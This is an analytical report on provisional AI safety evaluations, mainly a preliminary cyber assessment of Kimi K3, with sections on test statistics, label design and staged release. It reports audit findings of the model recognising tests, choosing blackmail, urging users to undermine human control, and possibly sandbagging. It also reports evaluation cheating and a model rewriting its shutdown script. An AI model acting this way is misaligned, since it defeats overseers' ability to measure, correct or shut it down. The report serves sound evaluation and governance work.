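When a test is weak, the conclusion depends mostly on the starting estimate. Two people who disagree about a model before the test will still disagree after it, and both can be reasoning correctly. A better test brings their estimates closer together, provided they agree on how good the test is.

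Nobody knows what share of real dangerous models a five-day test would catch. Measuring it would require running the test on a set of models already known to be dangerous. Evaluators can approximate this by training a model to have a hidden ability and checking whether colleagues find it, but a planted ability may be easier or harder to find than one that arises in ordinary training.

Repeating the 55% test may not lower the chance of danger any further. If the second test made its mistakes independently of the first, a second clean result would lower the chance from 5% to 2.4%. But if it missed the same 45 models for the same reason, the chance would stay at 5% however many times the developer repeated it. The most serious weaknesses of the K3 assessment would cause the same mistakes each time.

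K3's result was also less clean than the one in this example. K3 failed all 41 exploit tasks but completed a network attack, and the institutes had not published a score that would count as dangerous. Without such a threshold, readers can disagree about whether K3's single success is cause for alarm.

### Tests that hold a model back

If testers don't bring out a model's full abilities, which is called under-elicitation, the model looks weaker than it is. AISI did not tune its setup for the other open-weight models it reported on in July, and it planned to test K3 the same way once the weights were out. A determined user has months to do that tuning.

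The token limit can have a larger effect. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how models' performance changed as their token budgets grew. About 8% of AISI's shorter cybersecurity tasks required at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens.

A tight token limit makes a test underestimate models most on long tasks, because models need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. AISI estimated the length of the longest tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would take. It was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

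AISI therefore recommends publishing a curve of the score at each token budget. If the curve is still rising when the tokens run out, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. If it has levelled off, more tokens would probably not help. On a benchmark of health questions, for example, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget, perhaps because models gain most from extra computing when they can check their own work.

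The most useful detail missing from the published assessment of K3 is how the nine failed attempts ended. A larger budget would have produced more successes if K3 was still making progress when it reached 100 million tokens, but would have changed little if it was stuck repeating the same mistake. The assessment gives only the average step, though the institutes could have found out how each attempt ended from their logs, without running new tests.

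Short tests are better at ranking models than at finding their limits. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a statistical method that can distinguish successive generations of models using 20 runs cut off at a million tokens. The full evaluation ran each of 107 tasks five times, with up to 50 million tokens per run. But the researchers found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model could solve. A short test can therefore show that K3 is behind another model but still give a poor idea of the hardest attack K3 could carry out.

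A second evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, supports the general picture. It found K3 considerably more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long sessions. K3 kept track of the attack and recovered better when an approach failed. In vulnerability research, K3 did relevant work but did not turn it into an attack with a confirmed effect, much as in ExploitBench. Agreement between different testers using different tasks is stronger evidence than the same number of extra runs on one benchmark, because the two teams are less likely to miss the same things.

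Neither result covers what K3 could do after someone trains it further for hacking, which is what a worst-case fine-tuning test measures. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of training K3 on an Anthropic model's answers. The Decoder suggests that such answers would have taught K3 a lot about programming but little about exploits, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. This is speculation, but if it is right, K3 may lack hacking examples more than ability, and other people can supply those examples by training it further.

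### Models that recognise a test

K3 can often tell when someone is testing it, which may change how it behaves. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested whether K3 would act harmfully of its own accord by giving it invented situations in which it could blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die. Agarwal read 100 transcripts from the hosted model, and K3 had written in every one that the situation was a test. It named the type of test in 42 transcripts, and in 53 it named Anthropic, whose researchers had devised the scenarios.

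Agarwal did the audit alone. The two AI systems that graded the same 100 transcripts found such statements in fewer of them, 93 and 73. All three counts are far above those for two of the comparison models. GPT-4o never identified the scenarios as a test, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did so about 1% of the time.

Recognising the test did not always make K3 behave well. When Agarwal ran the published weights, K3 recognised the blackmail scenario as a test in 91% of cases and still chose blackmail in about a quarter of them. In the scenario where a person could die, it recognised the test 98% of the time and never took the harmful action. K3 might refuse in real life as well, or it might have refused only because it recognised what was being tested, and running the scenario another thousand times would not show which.

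The effect on tests of hacking ability is less clear. A model could deliberately fail them and so appear harmless, though nothing in the published results suggests that K3 did. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) raises the same possibility in biology. Claude Opus 4.6 gave people less help than expected in one trial, and the researchers could not tell whether it was less able or had recognised the trial and deliberately held back.

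Recognizing that it is being tested could also raise K3's score, because a model has less reason to refuse to attack a network it believes is simulated. K3 may therefore be less willing to attack a real company than it was to attack the test network. This hardly matters for an open-weight model, because users can remove its refusals.

Simulated networks are fairly easy to recognise. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent working inside one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it. In July it reported finding cheating in all of its cybersecurity evaluations. Cheating inflates a score, and it matters most when successes are rare. The published assessment of K3 does not mention whether the testers checked the model's one complete attack for cheating. If that attack did not count, K3 would have succeeded in none of its ten attempts,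 and the highest success rate consistent with that result would be about 26%.

Running more trials does not help if the model has identified the test or found a shortcut. Testers have to read the transcripts for signs of either, then change the environment and see whether the score changes. Two people can read ten long transcripts in a few days, which is one of the few advantages of a small test if the schedule leaves time for it.

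### A different version from the one people download

The institutes tested the model that Moonshot was hosting in mid-July. People who download K3 get the weights without Moonshot's servers, filters or settings. Agarwal's audit shows how much difference that can make. Agarwal tested K3 once through Moonshot's service, with step-by-step reasoning on and a filter in place, and once as published weights on another company's servers, with reasoning off and no filter.

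| Measure | Moonshot's service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chose blackmail in the scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Tried to persuade a user to help undermine human control | 7% | 95% |
| Honesty under pressure, from 0 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.51 |

Agarwal changed the reasoning setting and the filter together, so the audit cannot show how much each change contributed. That may not matter for a release decision, because anyone with the weights can make both changes. Tests of the hosted service would therefore have overstated the safety of the model that people can run.

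The filter had an even larger effect in biology. Agarwal tested K3 on 1,273 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could be relevant to weapons. Through Moonshot's service, about 93% came back blank. When run from the published weights, K3 answered 88.9% correctly, slightly more than GPT-4o's 85.0%. A tester who relied on the hosted service would have measured the filter and learned almost nothing about what K3 knows. If the filter was already running in July, it could also have blocked the harmless laboratory questions that a five-day plan depends on.

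This problem is smaller for the hacking results, because K3 attempted the tasks even on Moonshot's servers. But the institutes could not compare the hosted model with the weights, which Moonshot had not yet published. Repeating the ten network attempts on the published weights would have been an easy way to check whether the July results still held.

### The fields nobody tested

The K3 assessment covered only cybersecurity. In its study of other open-weight models, AISI warned against drawing any conclusions about other fields from such tests. Biology is the most important gap because biological harm could be as hard to reverse as the model's release.

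Adding one biology test to the week would not have filled the gap. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* found no biology evaluation comparable to The Last Ones, a cybersecurity test on which success rises fairly steadily as models improve. Models' help in biology is more uneven and depends on the stage of the work. A model may be good at finding errors in a written laboratory procedure but much less useful for designing a new one.

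A small biology study of K3 came out in November, more than three months after Moonshot published the weights. The developers of another model, Beam, ran it to learn whether Beam would give more help with dangerous biology than K3 already did. They gave ten people Beam and ten people K3, without telling them which, and experts scored the protocols the participants wrote. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the K3 users averaged 6.6 points and the Beam users 0.4.

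One K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total, while the other nine averaged about 1.1. This person may have had unusual skill or luck, and a different ten people could easily have produced a different ranking. The Beam researchers describe the result as evidence that their model has a slight safety advantage in this setting. They did not test the protocols in a laboratory. The study also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether K3 helped anyone do better than they would have with a search engine.

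Discarding the high score as an outlier would still be a mistake. If the worry is that a model might help a rare, capable person do something terrible, the person who scored 56 is the most interesting participant in the study. The researchers could learn more by giving that person similar tasks with and without K3 than by recruiting ten more volunteers.

### What the assessment supported

The institutes' main finding, that K3 was well behind the leading US models on these tasks, is sound. K3 trailed by a wide margin in both tests, and only severe under-elicitation could explain gaps that large. The institutes were also justified in writing that K3 can attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone gives it access. One genuine success is enough to show that the ability exists, though ten attempts leave its reliability very uncertain.

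But to judge what a release adds, K3 should be compared with the models people could already download, because the leading models were hosted and their developers still controlled access. The best downloadable model was GLM-5.2, and K3 did better on both tests. The four models known to have completed The Last Ones before K3 were all hosted. The July results were therefore partly a warning about marginal risk.

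The test results could not support a claim that K3 was safe to publish, and the institutes did not make one. Such a claim would have required a threshold set in advance, as well as evidence on biology, on what K3 could do after fine-tuning, and on how much harm a model at this level could cause in defended networks. The institutes could not get most of this from five days of testing a hosted model.

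A fuller assessment takes somewhat longer. CAISI (2026) finished its full assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the developer released the model. Its 21-page report covers security and safeguards as well as general ability. At the same pace, a full assessment of K3 would have been ready on 7 August, eleven days after Moonshot published the weights.

No such assessment appears to have followed. The institutes updated the K3 page on 12 August without saying what they had changed, and it still describes the results as preliminary. AISI had said in July that it intended to test K3's published weights, but its blog posts up to 26 October list no such test. AISI later published results for K3's successor, K3.1 Pro.

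## How to label a provisional finding

UK AISI and CAISI put the word "preliminary" in the title of their Kimi K3 assessment. Readers could tell from this that the conclusions might change, but not which ones or when. A useful label lets someone who never opens the full report see what the evaluators tested, what they left out, how sure they are and what would change their conclusion.

The table lists eleven fields that would do this and compares them with the K3 notice, as updated on 12 August 2026.

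| Field | Why a reader needs it | In the Kimi K3 notice |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The download may differ from the model tested | K3 as Moonshot hosted it; no version number |
| Access | Limited access rules out some tests | Hosting limited the tests; no details |
| Days of testing | Little time means few repeats and checks | Not stated |
| Elicitation effort | Other people may try harder | Token limit and attempts for the network test; nothing on tuning |
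| Tests omitted | A gap can look like a clean result | "A selective set" of tests; no list of the rest |
| Comparison models | They show what a release would add | GLM-5.2 named; US models not named |
| Uncertainty | A small test can mislead by chance | Error bars on the charts; no range for the network success rate |
| Exact claim | Readers should not have to infer it | Clear |
| Claims not made | Readers tend to generalise | Limits of the simulated network; nothing on biology |
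| Date of next test | Someone can check whether it happened | None |
| Expiry condition | Old results stay online | None |

The institutes limited their most worrying claim to attacks on "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" to which someone has already given K3 access.

Six days earlier, AISI had filled in more of the fields in its study of other open-weight models. It warned that it had probably underestimated the models, named its next test, and treated its network results as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it had fewer networks to test on. The joint notice would have been more useful with the same three statements.

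### What drug labels tell doctors

American drug labels carry a standard statement about early evidence. FDA's *Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2019), a guide for drug companies, gives this example: "This indication is approved under accelerated approval based on tumor response rate." Companies should then add that continued approval "may be contingent upon verification and description of clinical benefit" in a later trial. They put the statement directly after the disease the drug treats, without a separate heading, so a doctor looking up the drug's use is likely to see it.

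The FDA thinks naming the surrogate may sometimes be enough to convey the uncertainty. In other cases it wants the label to name the benefit not yet established, such as longer survival. That addition would help most readers, because a patient may not know, as a cancer specialist does, that a tumour can shrink without the patient living longer.

The label changes as evidence comes in. If the confirmatory trial succeeds, the company removes or revises the statement. If the FDA withdraws approval for one use of a drug that stays on sale for others, it can require the label to warn doctors that evidence for that use is lacking. The FDA's *Project Confirm* also publishes separate lists of cancer approvals that are awaiting confirmation, confirmed or withdrawn. But the standard label wording gives no date for the confirmatory trial, so readers cannot tell from it whether the trial is late.

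The European Union handles this partly through an expiry date. A conditional marketing authorisation, its nearest equivalent to accelerated approval, lasts one year, and the company has to apply to renew it. The drug's leaflet also carries a black triangle, which means regulators are monitoring it especially closely. But the triangle appears on many other new medicines, including ones with full authorisation, so a patient can't tell from it whether anyone has proved the drug's benefit. A symbol for "provisional" on AI evaluations would have the same weakness.

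When the FDA proposed its wording, two industry groups objected that the sentence on continued approval could make doctors, patients and insurers think these drugs had met a lower standard, according to Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval Labeling Caveat Draws Industry Ire*. They were partly right, because the FDA does require sound trials to establish the effect on the surrogate. The uncertainty is about whether that effect will help patients. The agency kept the sentence in its final guide. A good label separates what the tests established from what the result implies, and an AI label should do the same. The evidence that K3 is far behind the US models on two tests is solid, but what that gap means for the danger of publishing K3 is much less certain.

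### Whether readers understand the wording

The FDA has tested its label wording on the public. In an experiment described in FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for Office of Management and Budget Review* (2022), people looked at a website for an invented drug. One group saw no statement about accelerated approval, another saw wording based on the label for doctors, and a third saw a plain version. The third group read that the drug had returned blood counts to normal in a trial, that nobody yet knew whether it helped people live longer or feel better, and that studies were continuing.

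In the preliminary results, the plain version helped people understand, but understanding was low overall. The FDA planned to repeat the experiment with cancer survivors and carers, who know more of the vocabulary. It also planned to test shorter versions, because a commenter had suggested leaving out the sentence on unknown outcomes. Industry commenters feared that too much disclosure would put patients off useful drugs.

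Drug companies already leave out some of the information about a drug's accelerated approval. The FDA cites an analysis of their websites for such drugs, in which 27% of the sites did not mention the accelerated approval at all. Among the statements that did appear, 84% gave the basis for approval, the part most favorable to the drug, while 68% mentioned the unknown outcomes and 47% mentioned confirmatory trials.

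*Study: Patients may not understand evidentiary differences for conditionally approved drugs* (Craven, 2026) describes a more recent survey that also gives little reason to rely on a disclaimer. Researchers asked cancer survivors about a hypothetical drug approved under a proposed new pathway. Most seemed unaware that such a drug would need less evidence than an ordinary one, and the sample disclaimer may not have made this clear. Most also appeared less willing to join a clinical trial if they could get a conditionally approved drug instead. A misunderstood label can therefore slow the research needed to test a provisional finding.

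Doctors could explain the uncertainty to patients in person. *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices* reports a survey in which 69% of doctors thought patients should definitely be told that an accelerated-approval drug's effect on a clinical endpoint is unknown, and another 27% thought they probably should be. But 70% also said they generally tell patients that new drugs and devices usually improve on older ones, which could undo the warning. The survey recorded what doctors say and believe, so it does not show how well they understand the label.

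Readers may also not be told about the uncertainties. A study by Cherla and colleagues, discussed in AJMC (2025), looked at cancer drugs approved from 2019 to 2022 and found that the FDA passed on to doctors fewer than half of the important uncertainties about the trials that its own reviewers had recorded.

Nobody seems to have run comparable experiments on AI safety reports, whose readers include journalists, officials and security staff and so differ from patients. Still, the drug studies support stating the unknown outcome directly in ordinary words, though they also suggest that many readers will misunderstand it anyway. An evaluator could test a draft label by asking twenty people from its intended audience what they think the model can do.

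### How AI evaluators describe their limits

METR often tells readers how little time it had. Its report on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, quoted by miclchen, said the work "was conducted over only three weeks". METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. These statements are honest and easy to copy, but readers cannot tell from them what more time would have added. METR's later report on GPT-5.6 Sol was more informative because it showed how much the estimate depended on how METR counted cheating.

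A stated number of days also needs a standard of comparison. Under AEF-1, a 2025 standard that miclchen quotes, at least 20 business days are often necessary for substantially new systems, which matches the figure in the European code. A newcomer would learn much more from "five working days, against a recommended 20" than from "five working days".

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or scheme against their users, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It received one version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, before the release on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest. According to the system card, it expected the experiments it needed to take "a significant amount of time".

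This was a reasonable decision because it is hard to tell whether a model is hiding something. A few days of reassuring conversations would have been weak evidence, and readers might have taken Apollo's name as an endorsement. Anthropic also printed the decision in the system card, which mattered because readers would otherwise not have known that a specialist had looked at the model and reached no conclusion.

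Several groups have proposed standards for what evaluation reports should contain. STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, covers how developers brought out the model's abilities, what they compared its scores with and how they interpreted the results. Bowen and colleagues focus on whether the safeguards were active during testing. In their demonstration, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on harmless questions about chemistry relevant to weapons. When the researchers turned the questions into dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%.

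The knowledge scores alone would make the two models look equally dangerous, and the compliance rates alone would make o1 look safe in any setting, so a label should give both. Bowen and colleagues suggest that o1 could be acceptable as a hosted model if OpenAI keeps its weights secure. For an open-weight model, the label should first give the result measured without safeguards.

Bowen and colleagues also propose that developers that do not want to publish raw scores at least disclose whether the model passed a danger threshold set in advance. That would make a label much shorter, but it would not have worked for K3 because the institutes had not published a threshold.

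### How the qualifiers disappeared

The K3 notice made its main finding easy to quote without its qualifier. The institutes placed K3 "significantly below the most recent frontier cyber-capable models" and said only at the end of the sentence that the evaluations were preliminary. The two points underneath repeat the comparison for each test without the word "preliminary". Shen, reporting for the South China Morning Post, quoted the comparison but ended the quotation before the qualifier. Neither the article's headline nor its opening paragraph mentioned that the tests were preliminary.

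Other headlines gave opposite impressions of the same results. The Decoder reported that K3 trailed "by a wide margin". Antipov (2026), in *17 из 32. «Убийца Fable 5» эпично провалил экзамен на виртуального взломщика*, told Russian readers that the "Fable 5 killer" had "epically failed" its hacking exam. TechInformed led with K3 completing a simulated network attack. A reader of the Russian headline would probably think K3 was harmless, while a reader of TechInformed's might think it could break into a real company. TechInformed's article did explain that one completed attempt did not show how reliably K3 could attack corporate networks.

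Some of the changes went beyond leaving words out. In *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback.’*, Callahan (2026) attributed the quoted phrase to the institutes, but it is not in their notice, at least not since the August update. The Decoder had used the phrase as its own description, without quotation marks, so a paraphrase may have become a quotation as it passed between outlets. Callahan said the findings were preliminary and uncertain, but then called the conclusions about safeguards "unambiguous".

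Politicians quoted the notice selectively. On 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quoted the finding about K3's safeguards in a letter to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Khanna used it as evidence of a security problem and did not mention how far K3 had trailed the US models. The quotation was accurate, and one of the letter's two references to the evaluation called it preliminary.

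The K3 notice kept its claims to the two tests, whereas Lutnick drew a political conclusion from an earlier CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek's models. In the announcement by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, he said, "The report is clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." He also called reliance on foreign AI dangerous and shortsighted. Because the government's own announcement included this conclusion, the finding had lost its qualifiers before journalists reported it.

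Evaluators cannot control headlines, but they can make the qualified version of a finding the easiest one to copy by putting the limits in the claim itself, as in "K3 completed one of ten simulated attacks on an undefended network." People quoting the finding can easily leave out a separate sentence that calls the results preliminary. Evaluators could also write the headline themselves and give officials the label before anyone drafts a press statement.

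### A model label and a bad one

This is how a label for the K3 assessment might look.

> **Provisional finding on Kimi K3's hacking ability, 23 July 2026**
>
> Kimi K3 can sometimes attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself, once someone gives it access. It succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. It did not build a complete attack from any of 41 known browser flaws. It did better than GLM-5.2, June's best open-weight model, and worse than leading US models (named in the full report). UK AISI and CAISI spent five working days testing the version on Moonshot's servers, without tuning their tools for it. They did not test the weights, any retrained copy, or abilities outside hacking. The results do not show that K3 is safe to publish. The institutes will test the published weights by 31 August 2026. The comparisons with other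 models expire then, or sooner if a modified copy does better.

Some of these details are assumptions. The institutes did not say how many days they spent or whether they tuned their tools, and they did not name the US models. The August deadline and the expiry condition are invented, since the notice had neither.

A bad label could use the same results.

> **Preliminary assessment: Kimi K3 poses limited cyber risk**
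>
> Kimi K3 performs far below leading models and cannot build working browser exploits. It completed a simulated attack in one case. These results are preliminary and may not reflect real-world performance. More testing may follow.

The bad label's heading describes risk, but the institutes measured ability. Risk also depends on who uses the model and how well the targets defend themselves, which neither test covered. The good label's heading limits the finding to hacking and gives its date.

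Saying that K3 "cannot build working browser exploits" treats 41 failures as proof of impossibility, although K3 could still succeed on a few per cent of similar flaws. The model label gives only the count. Calling the successful attack "one isolated case" makes it sound like a fluke. One success in ten might overstate or understate the true success rate, and the range from 0.3% to 45% shows both possibilities.

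The bad label compares K3 only with "leading models", which makes K3 look weak, and omits GLM-5.2, the best model people could already download.

The phrase "may not reflect real-world performance" doesn't indicate whether K3 would do better or worse outside the test. It might do worse against real defenders and better after someone trains it further. Readers can consider each possibility separately with the good label, because it states that the network was weakly defended and that nobody tested a retrained copy. It also specifies that the version tested was the one on Moonshot's servers and how many days were spent on it, both of which the bad label omits.

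"More testing may follow" does not commit anyone to further testing. If the institutes had promised a test by 31 August, outsiders could have asked about it on 1 September. The comparisons need an expiry date because models improve quickly. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack scenarios. Irregular later ran K3 on its own machines and recorded the first verified solution by an open-weight model it had tested. The model label gives no expiry date for the network success because a later failure would not show that K3 lacked the ability in July.

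### Objections to labelling

A serious objection to labels is that they can shift responsibility from the people who release a model to the people who read about it. The drug studies strengthen this objection, because many patients misunderstand even a plain warning. The objection is stronger still for AI, because a patient can refuse a drug after reading the label, but a hospital that suffers a cyberattack never had the chance to refuse the model used in the attack.

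A label should inform the release decision but never count as permission. It is most useful to the developer, to companies considering hosting the model and to security teams deciding what to fix first. Developers could also accept limits on how they use the label, such as agreeing not to advertise a provisional finding as proof that their model is safe. In the survey of doctors, 87% supported a similar limit, saying companies definitely or probably should not promote accelerated-approval drugs until confirmatory evidence exists.

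Evaluators might also use "preliminary" to excuse careless work. Some gaps in the K3 assessment came from Moonshot's hosting, which the institutes could not change. Others would have been easy to fill, such as the missing information on how the nine failed network attempts ended. A label should therefore distinguish tests the evaluators could not run, for lack of time or access, from tests they chose to skip. The expiry date also helps, because an evaluator that lets it pass has to explain why. Without one, a result can stay preliminary indefinitely, as K3's has. The FDA has a similar problem with what it calls "dangling" approvals, where the confirmatory trials did not verify a benefit but the drug remains on sale for that use.

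It may sometimes be better not to publish a finding, because a weak test that finds nothing can reassure people more than it should. Apollo avoided that risk with Claude Opus 4.6 by not publishing one. But if a model genuinely succeeds at a dangerous task even once, that is informative however short the test was. If the institutes had waited for a fuller assessment before publishing their K3 results, defenders would not have learned before the weights came out that a model they could soon face had completed the network attack.

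A missing report is also hard to interpret if officials can choose which results to release. Khanna's letter cites reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, and that it had been blocked from publishing assessment reports. If that is right, outsiders can no longer tell whether a missing report means CAISI found nothing, found something embarrassing or never ran the test.

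Evaluators can avoid most of this confusion by announcing each test before they know the result, then publishing either a labelled finding or a short statement that they reached no finding. They may have good reasons to withhold details, such as a working method of attack, but they rarely have good reasons to withhold the fact that a test took place. For an open-weight model, the statement can affect the release only if it is published before the weights are.

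## Deciding whether to release, stage or wait

A developer with a provisional finding can publish the weights, hold them back while testers keep working, or widen access in steps. Because nobody can reverse publication, the developer has a reason to wait even when the model is probably safe, and can estimate how strong that reason is.

### Why waiting has a value of its own

The idea comes from environmental economics. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, considers whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much it will be worth if left alone. A society that preserves the area can still develop it later, but development can't be undone. If better information is coming, preservation has extra value because the society can still act on it. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year in *Investment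 Decisions Under Uncertainty* and called it the "irreversibility effect".

Even someone who is not especially cautious, and cares only about average gains and losses, should count the lost chance to choose again as a disadvantage of an irreversible step.

But waiting has this value only if the developer could learn something that would change its decision. A developer that holds the weights back for a month without testing them, or that will release them regardless of the test results, loses a month of benefits and gains almost nothing.

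### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, and harm and benefit are measured in the same units. A model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, the chance that remained after a clean result in the earlier example of 1,000 models. Publishing a dangerous model does 100 units of harm. Publishing any model brings 20 units of benefit, 1 of them in the first month. Another month of testing would catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly stop 5% of safe ones.

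Publishing now is worth 20 minus 5% of 100, or 15. If the developer waits and publishes only after a clean result, three outcomes are possible.

| Outcome after a month of testing | Chance | Value if it happens | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model passes | 90.25% | 19 | 17.15 |
| Dangerous model passes | 1% | 19 − 100 = −81 | −0.81 |
| Test stops the model | 8.75% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 16.34 |

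Waiting is therefore worth about 16.3 units, 1.3 more than publishing now. The extra month reduces expected harm by 4 units and benefit by about 2.7. Of that lost benefit, 1 unit comes from the delay and the rest from models withheld because of the test.

Now suppose the developer could withdraw the model, and that a dangerous one would do 5 units of harm in the month before withdrawal. Releasing the model at once and testing it during that month is worth 17.1. Compared with waiting, the developer gains the first month's benefit of 1 and adds 0.2 units of expected harm, because there is a 4% chance that the model is dangerous and the test catches it. With the same evidence, it is therefore better to release a hosted model at once but hold back an open-weight one.

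A hosted model can still be worth delaying. If a dangerous model could do more than 25 units of harm in its first month, waiting would be better even if the developer could withdraw it completely.

### Which numbers are guesses

For a real model, every input would be at least partly a guess. The table shows how far each input can change, with the others held constant, before it becomes better to publish now.

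| Input | Value used | Waiting is better if it is | What an estimate could draw on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger | 5% | Above about 3% | Mostly judgment |
| Harm from a dangerous model | 100 | Above 67 | Mostly judgment |
| Total benefit | 20 | Below 35 | Use of similar models |
| Benefit in the first month | 1 | Below 2.5 | Early use of similar models |
| Dangerous models caught | 80% | Above 47% | Tests on models with planted abilities |
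| Safe models wrongly stopped | 5% | Below 12% | Tests on older models with no known harm |

The chance of danger is the hardest input to estimate, and it can change the decision. At 1%, publishing now is worth 19 and waiting is worth 17.7. At 10%, publishing now is worth 10 and waiting is worth 14.6. A developer that finds both estimates equally plausible should use their average, 5.5%, and wait.

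The size of the harm can matter even more, because the worst cases have no obvious upper limit. If the harm were 1,000 units, publishing now would be worth −30 and waiting would be worth 7.3. If it were more than about 1,700 units, even a clean result after a month would not justify publication.

The 80% catch rate applies to dangerous models that got past the earlier test. If the longer test tends to miss the same models as the short one, the true rate could easily fall below the 47% needed to justify the extra month. Testers should therefore spend the extra time on different tests, such as fine-tuning the weights, instead of repeating the same tasks.

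The example probably overstates the value of waiting, because a first-month benefit of 1 out of 20 assumes that the model stays equally useful for 20 months, and few models do. If the same total benefit were spread evenly over six months, the first month would be worth 3.3 and the value of waiting would fall to 14.2, below the 15 for publishing now. The harm might also shrink as the model aged, but a biological weapon made with an old model would be just as deadly.

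In this example, a clean result lowers the chance of danger from 5% to 1.1%, which is below the level that would justify another month of equally good testing. Testers would then have no good reason to ask for another month, though some developers may fear that they always will.

### Vetted testers, hosted access and gated downloads

A developer can also give some people access while it waits. The most cautious way is to give a few vetted outsiders the weights, or supervised access to them, under contract. These testers can then run fine-tuning tests that are not possible through hosted access. The public does not benefit during this stage, and the testers have to keep any copies they hold secure.

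Offering the model as a hosted service before publishing its weights provides some of the benefit sooner. Suppose the service provides half of the first month's benefit in the example, and a dangerous model still does 5 units of harm before it is withdrawn. Hosting the model for a month and publishing the weights only after a clean result is then worth 16.6, compared with 16.3 for waiting with no access. Filters on the service might reduce the harm further. But a hosted service is little use to a hospital that can't send patient records to another company, or to people without reliable internet.

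With gated downloads, the developer checks who people are before giving them the weights. This suits researchers who need to study a model's internal workings, but it is much closer to publication than it looks, because each approved user has a complete copy. If 100 users each had an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. Licence terms add little protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

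Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages because of concern about dual use, since defenders and attackers can use the same abilities. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI, vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Wider access and a hosted service followed, and Z.AI published the full weights once it had finished its safety evaluations and release preparations. This is the developer's own account, and it does not include how long each stage lasted or what result would have stopped the release.

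Moonshot also hosted Kimi K3 first, but it had already announced when it would publish the weights. A stage protects the public only if the developer is willing to stop at the end of it. A fixed date for the next stage makes stopping unlikely, especially once customers have planned around it.

### The three zones of Concordia AI and Z.AI

Developers also need a rule to decide which models to stage. Concordia AI and Z.AI sort models into three zones in their November 2026 framework.

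| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, including from modified copies | Publish the weights, with documentation and later monitoring |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with added measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Restrict access or release in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a red line for a specific danger, such as biological weapons | Suspend or postpone release and reassess |

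To judge how dangerous a model is, developers consider where people will run it, who might misuse it, what it could do after hostile fine-tuning, and how well society could withstand the harm. Concordia AI and Z.AI want one overall judgment instead of a separate test for each factor. They also want open-weight models to count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than hosted models.

If a risk assessment includes society's defences, a model could be too dangerous to release this year and acceptable next year, after software companies have fixed the flaws it can exploit. Waiting can therefore reduce the harm from a release, as well as give the developer time to learn more about it. The worked example leaves out this reduction in harm. But published weights reach every country at once, so a developer would have to consider the countries with the weakest defences as well as its own.

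The yellow zone is difficult to apply to open weights because a hosted service's identity checks and filters no longer help once the developer publishes the weights. Unless the developer has reduced the danger in training, for example by filtering the data, it needs new evidence that the model belongs in the green zone before moving from a restricted service to public weights.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

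On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of a policy that sets conditions for releasing weights. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek rates a model separately in each field, so a dangerous ability in one field is visible even when the overall score is mediocre.

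A detailed account by 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, gives the conditions for each tier.

| Tier | The model's level in a given field | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against red lines; safeguards, preferably ones that last after release; tests without outer filters; staged release considered; approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
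| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | No publication unless the analysis shows a documented safety margin |

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a useful case for trying out DeepSeek's rules. Its July hacking results fell between those of GLM-5.2 and the leading US models, which would put it in L2 for cyberattacks. Moonshot would then have needed a test without outer filters, and tests in the other three fields, before publishing the model. The preliminary assessment by UK AISI and CAISI included neither.

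The requirement to test without filters is the strongest part of the policy. Concordia AI had recently evaluated a version of DeepSeek's V4-Pro at the company's request. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in Concordia's tests, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. The result is also some evidence against Concordia AI and Z.AI's decision to leave loss of control out of their own framework. They left it out because they saw no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

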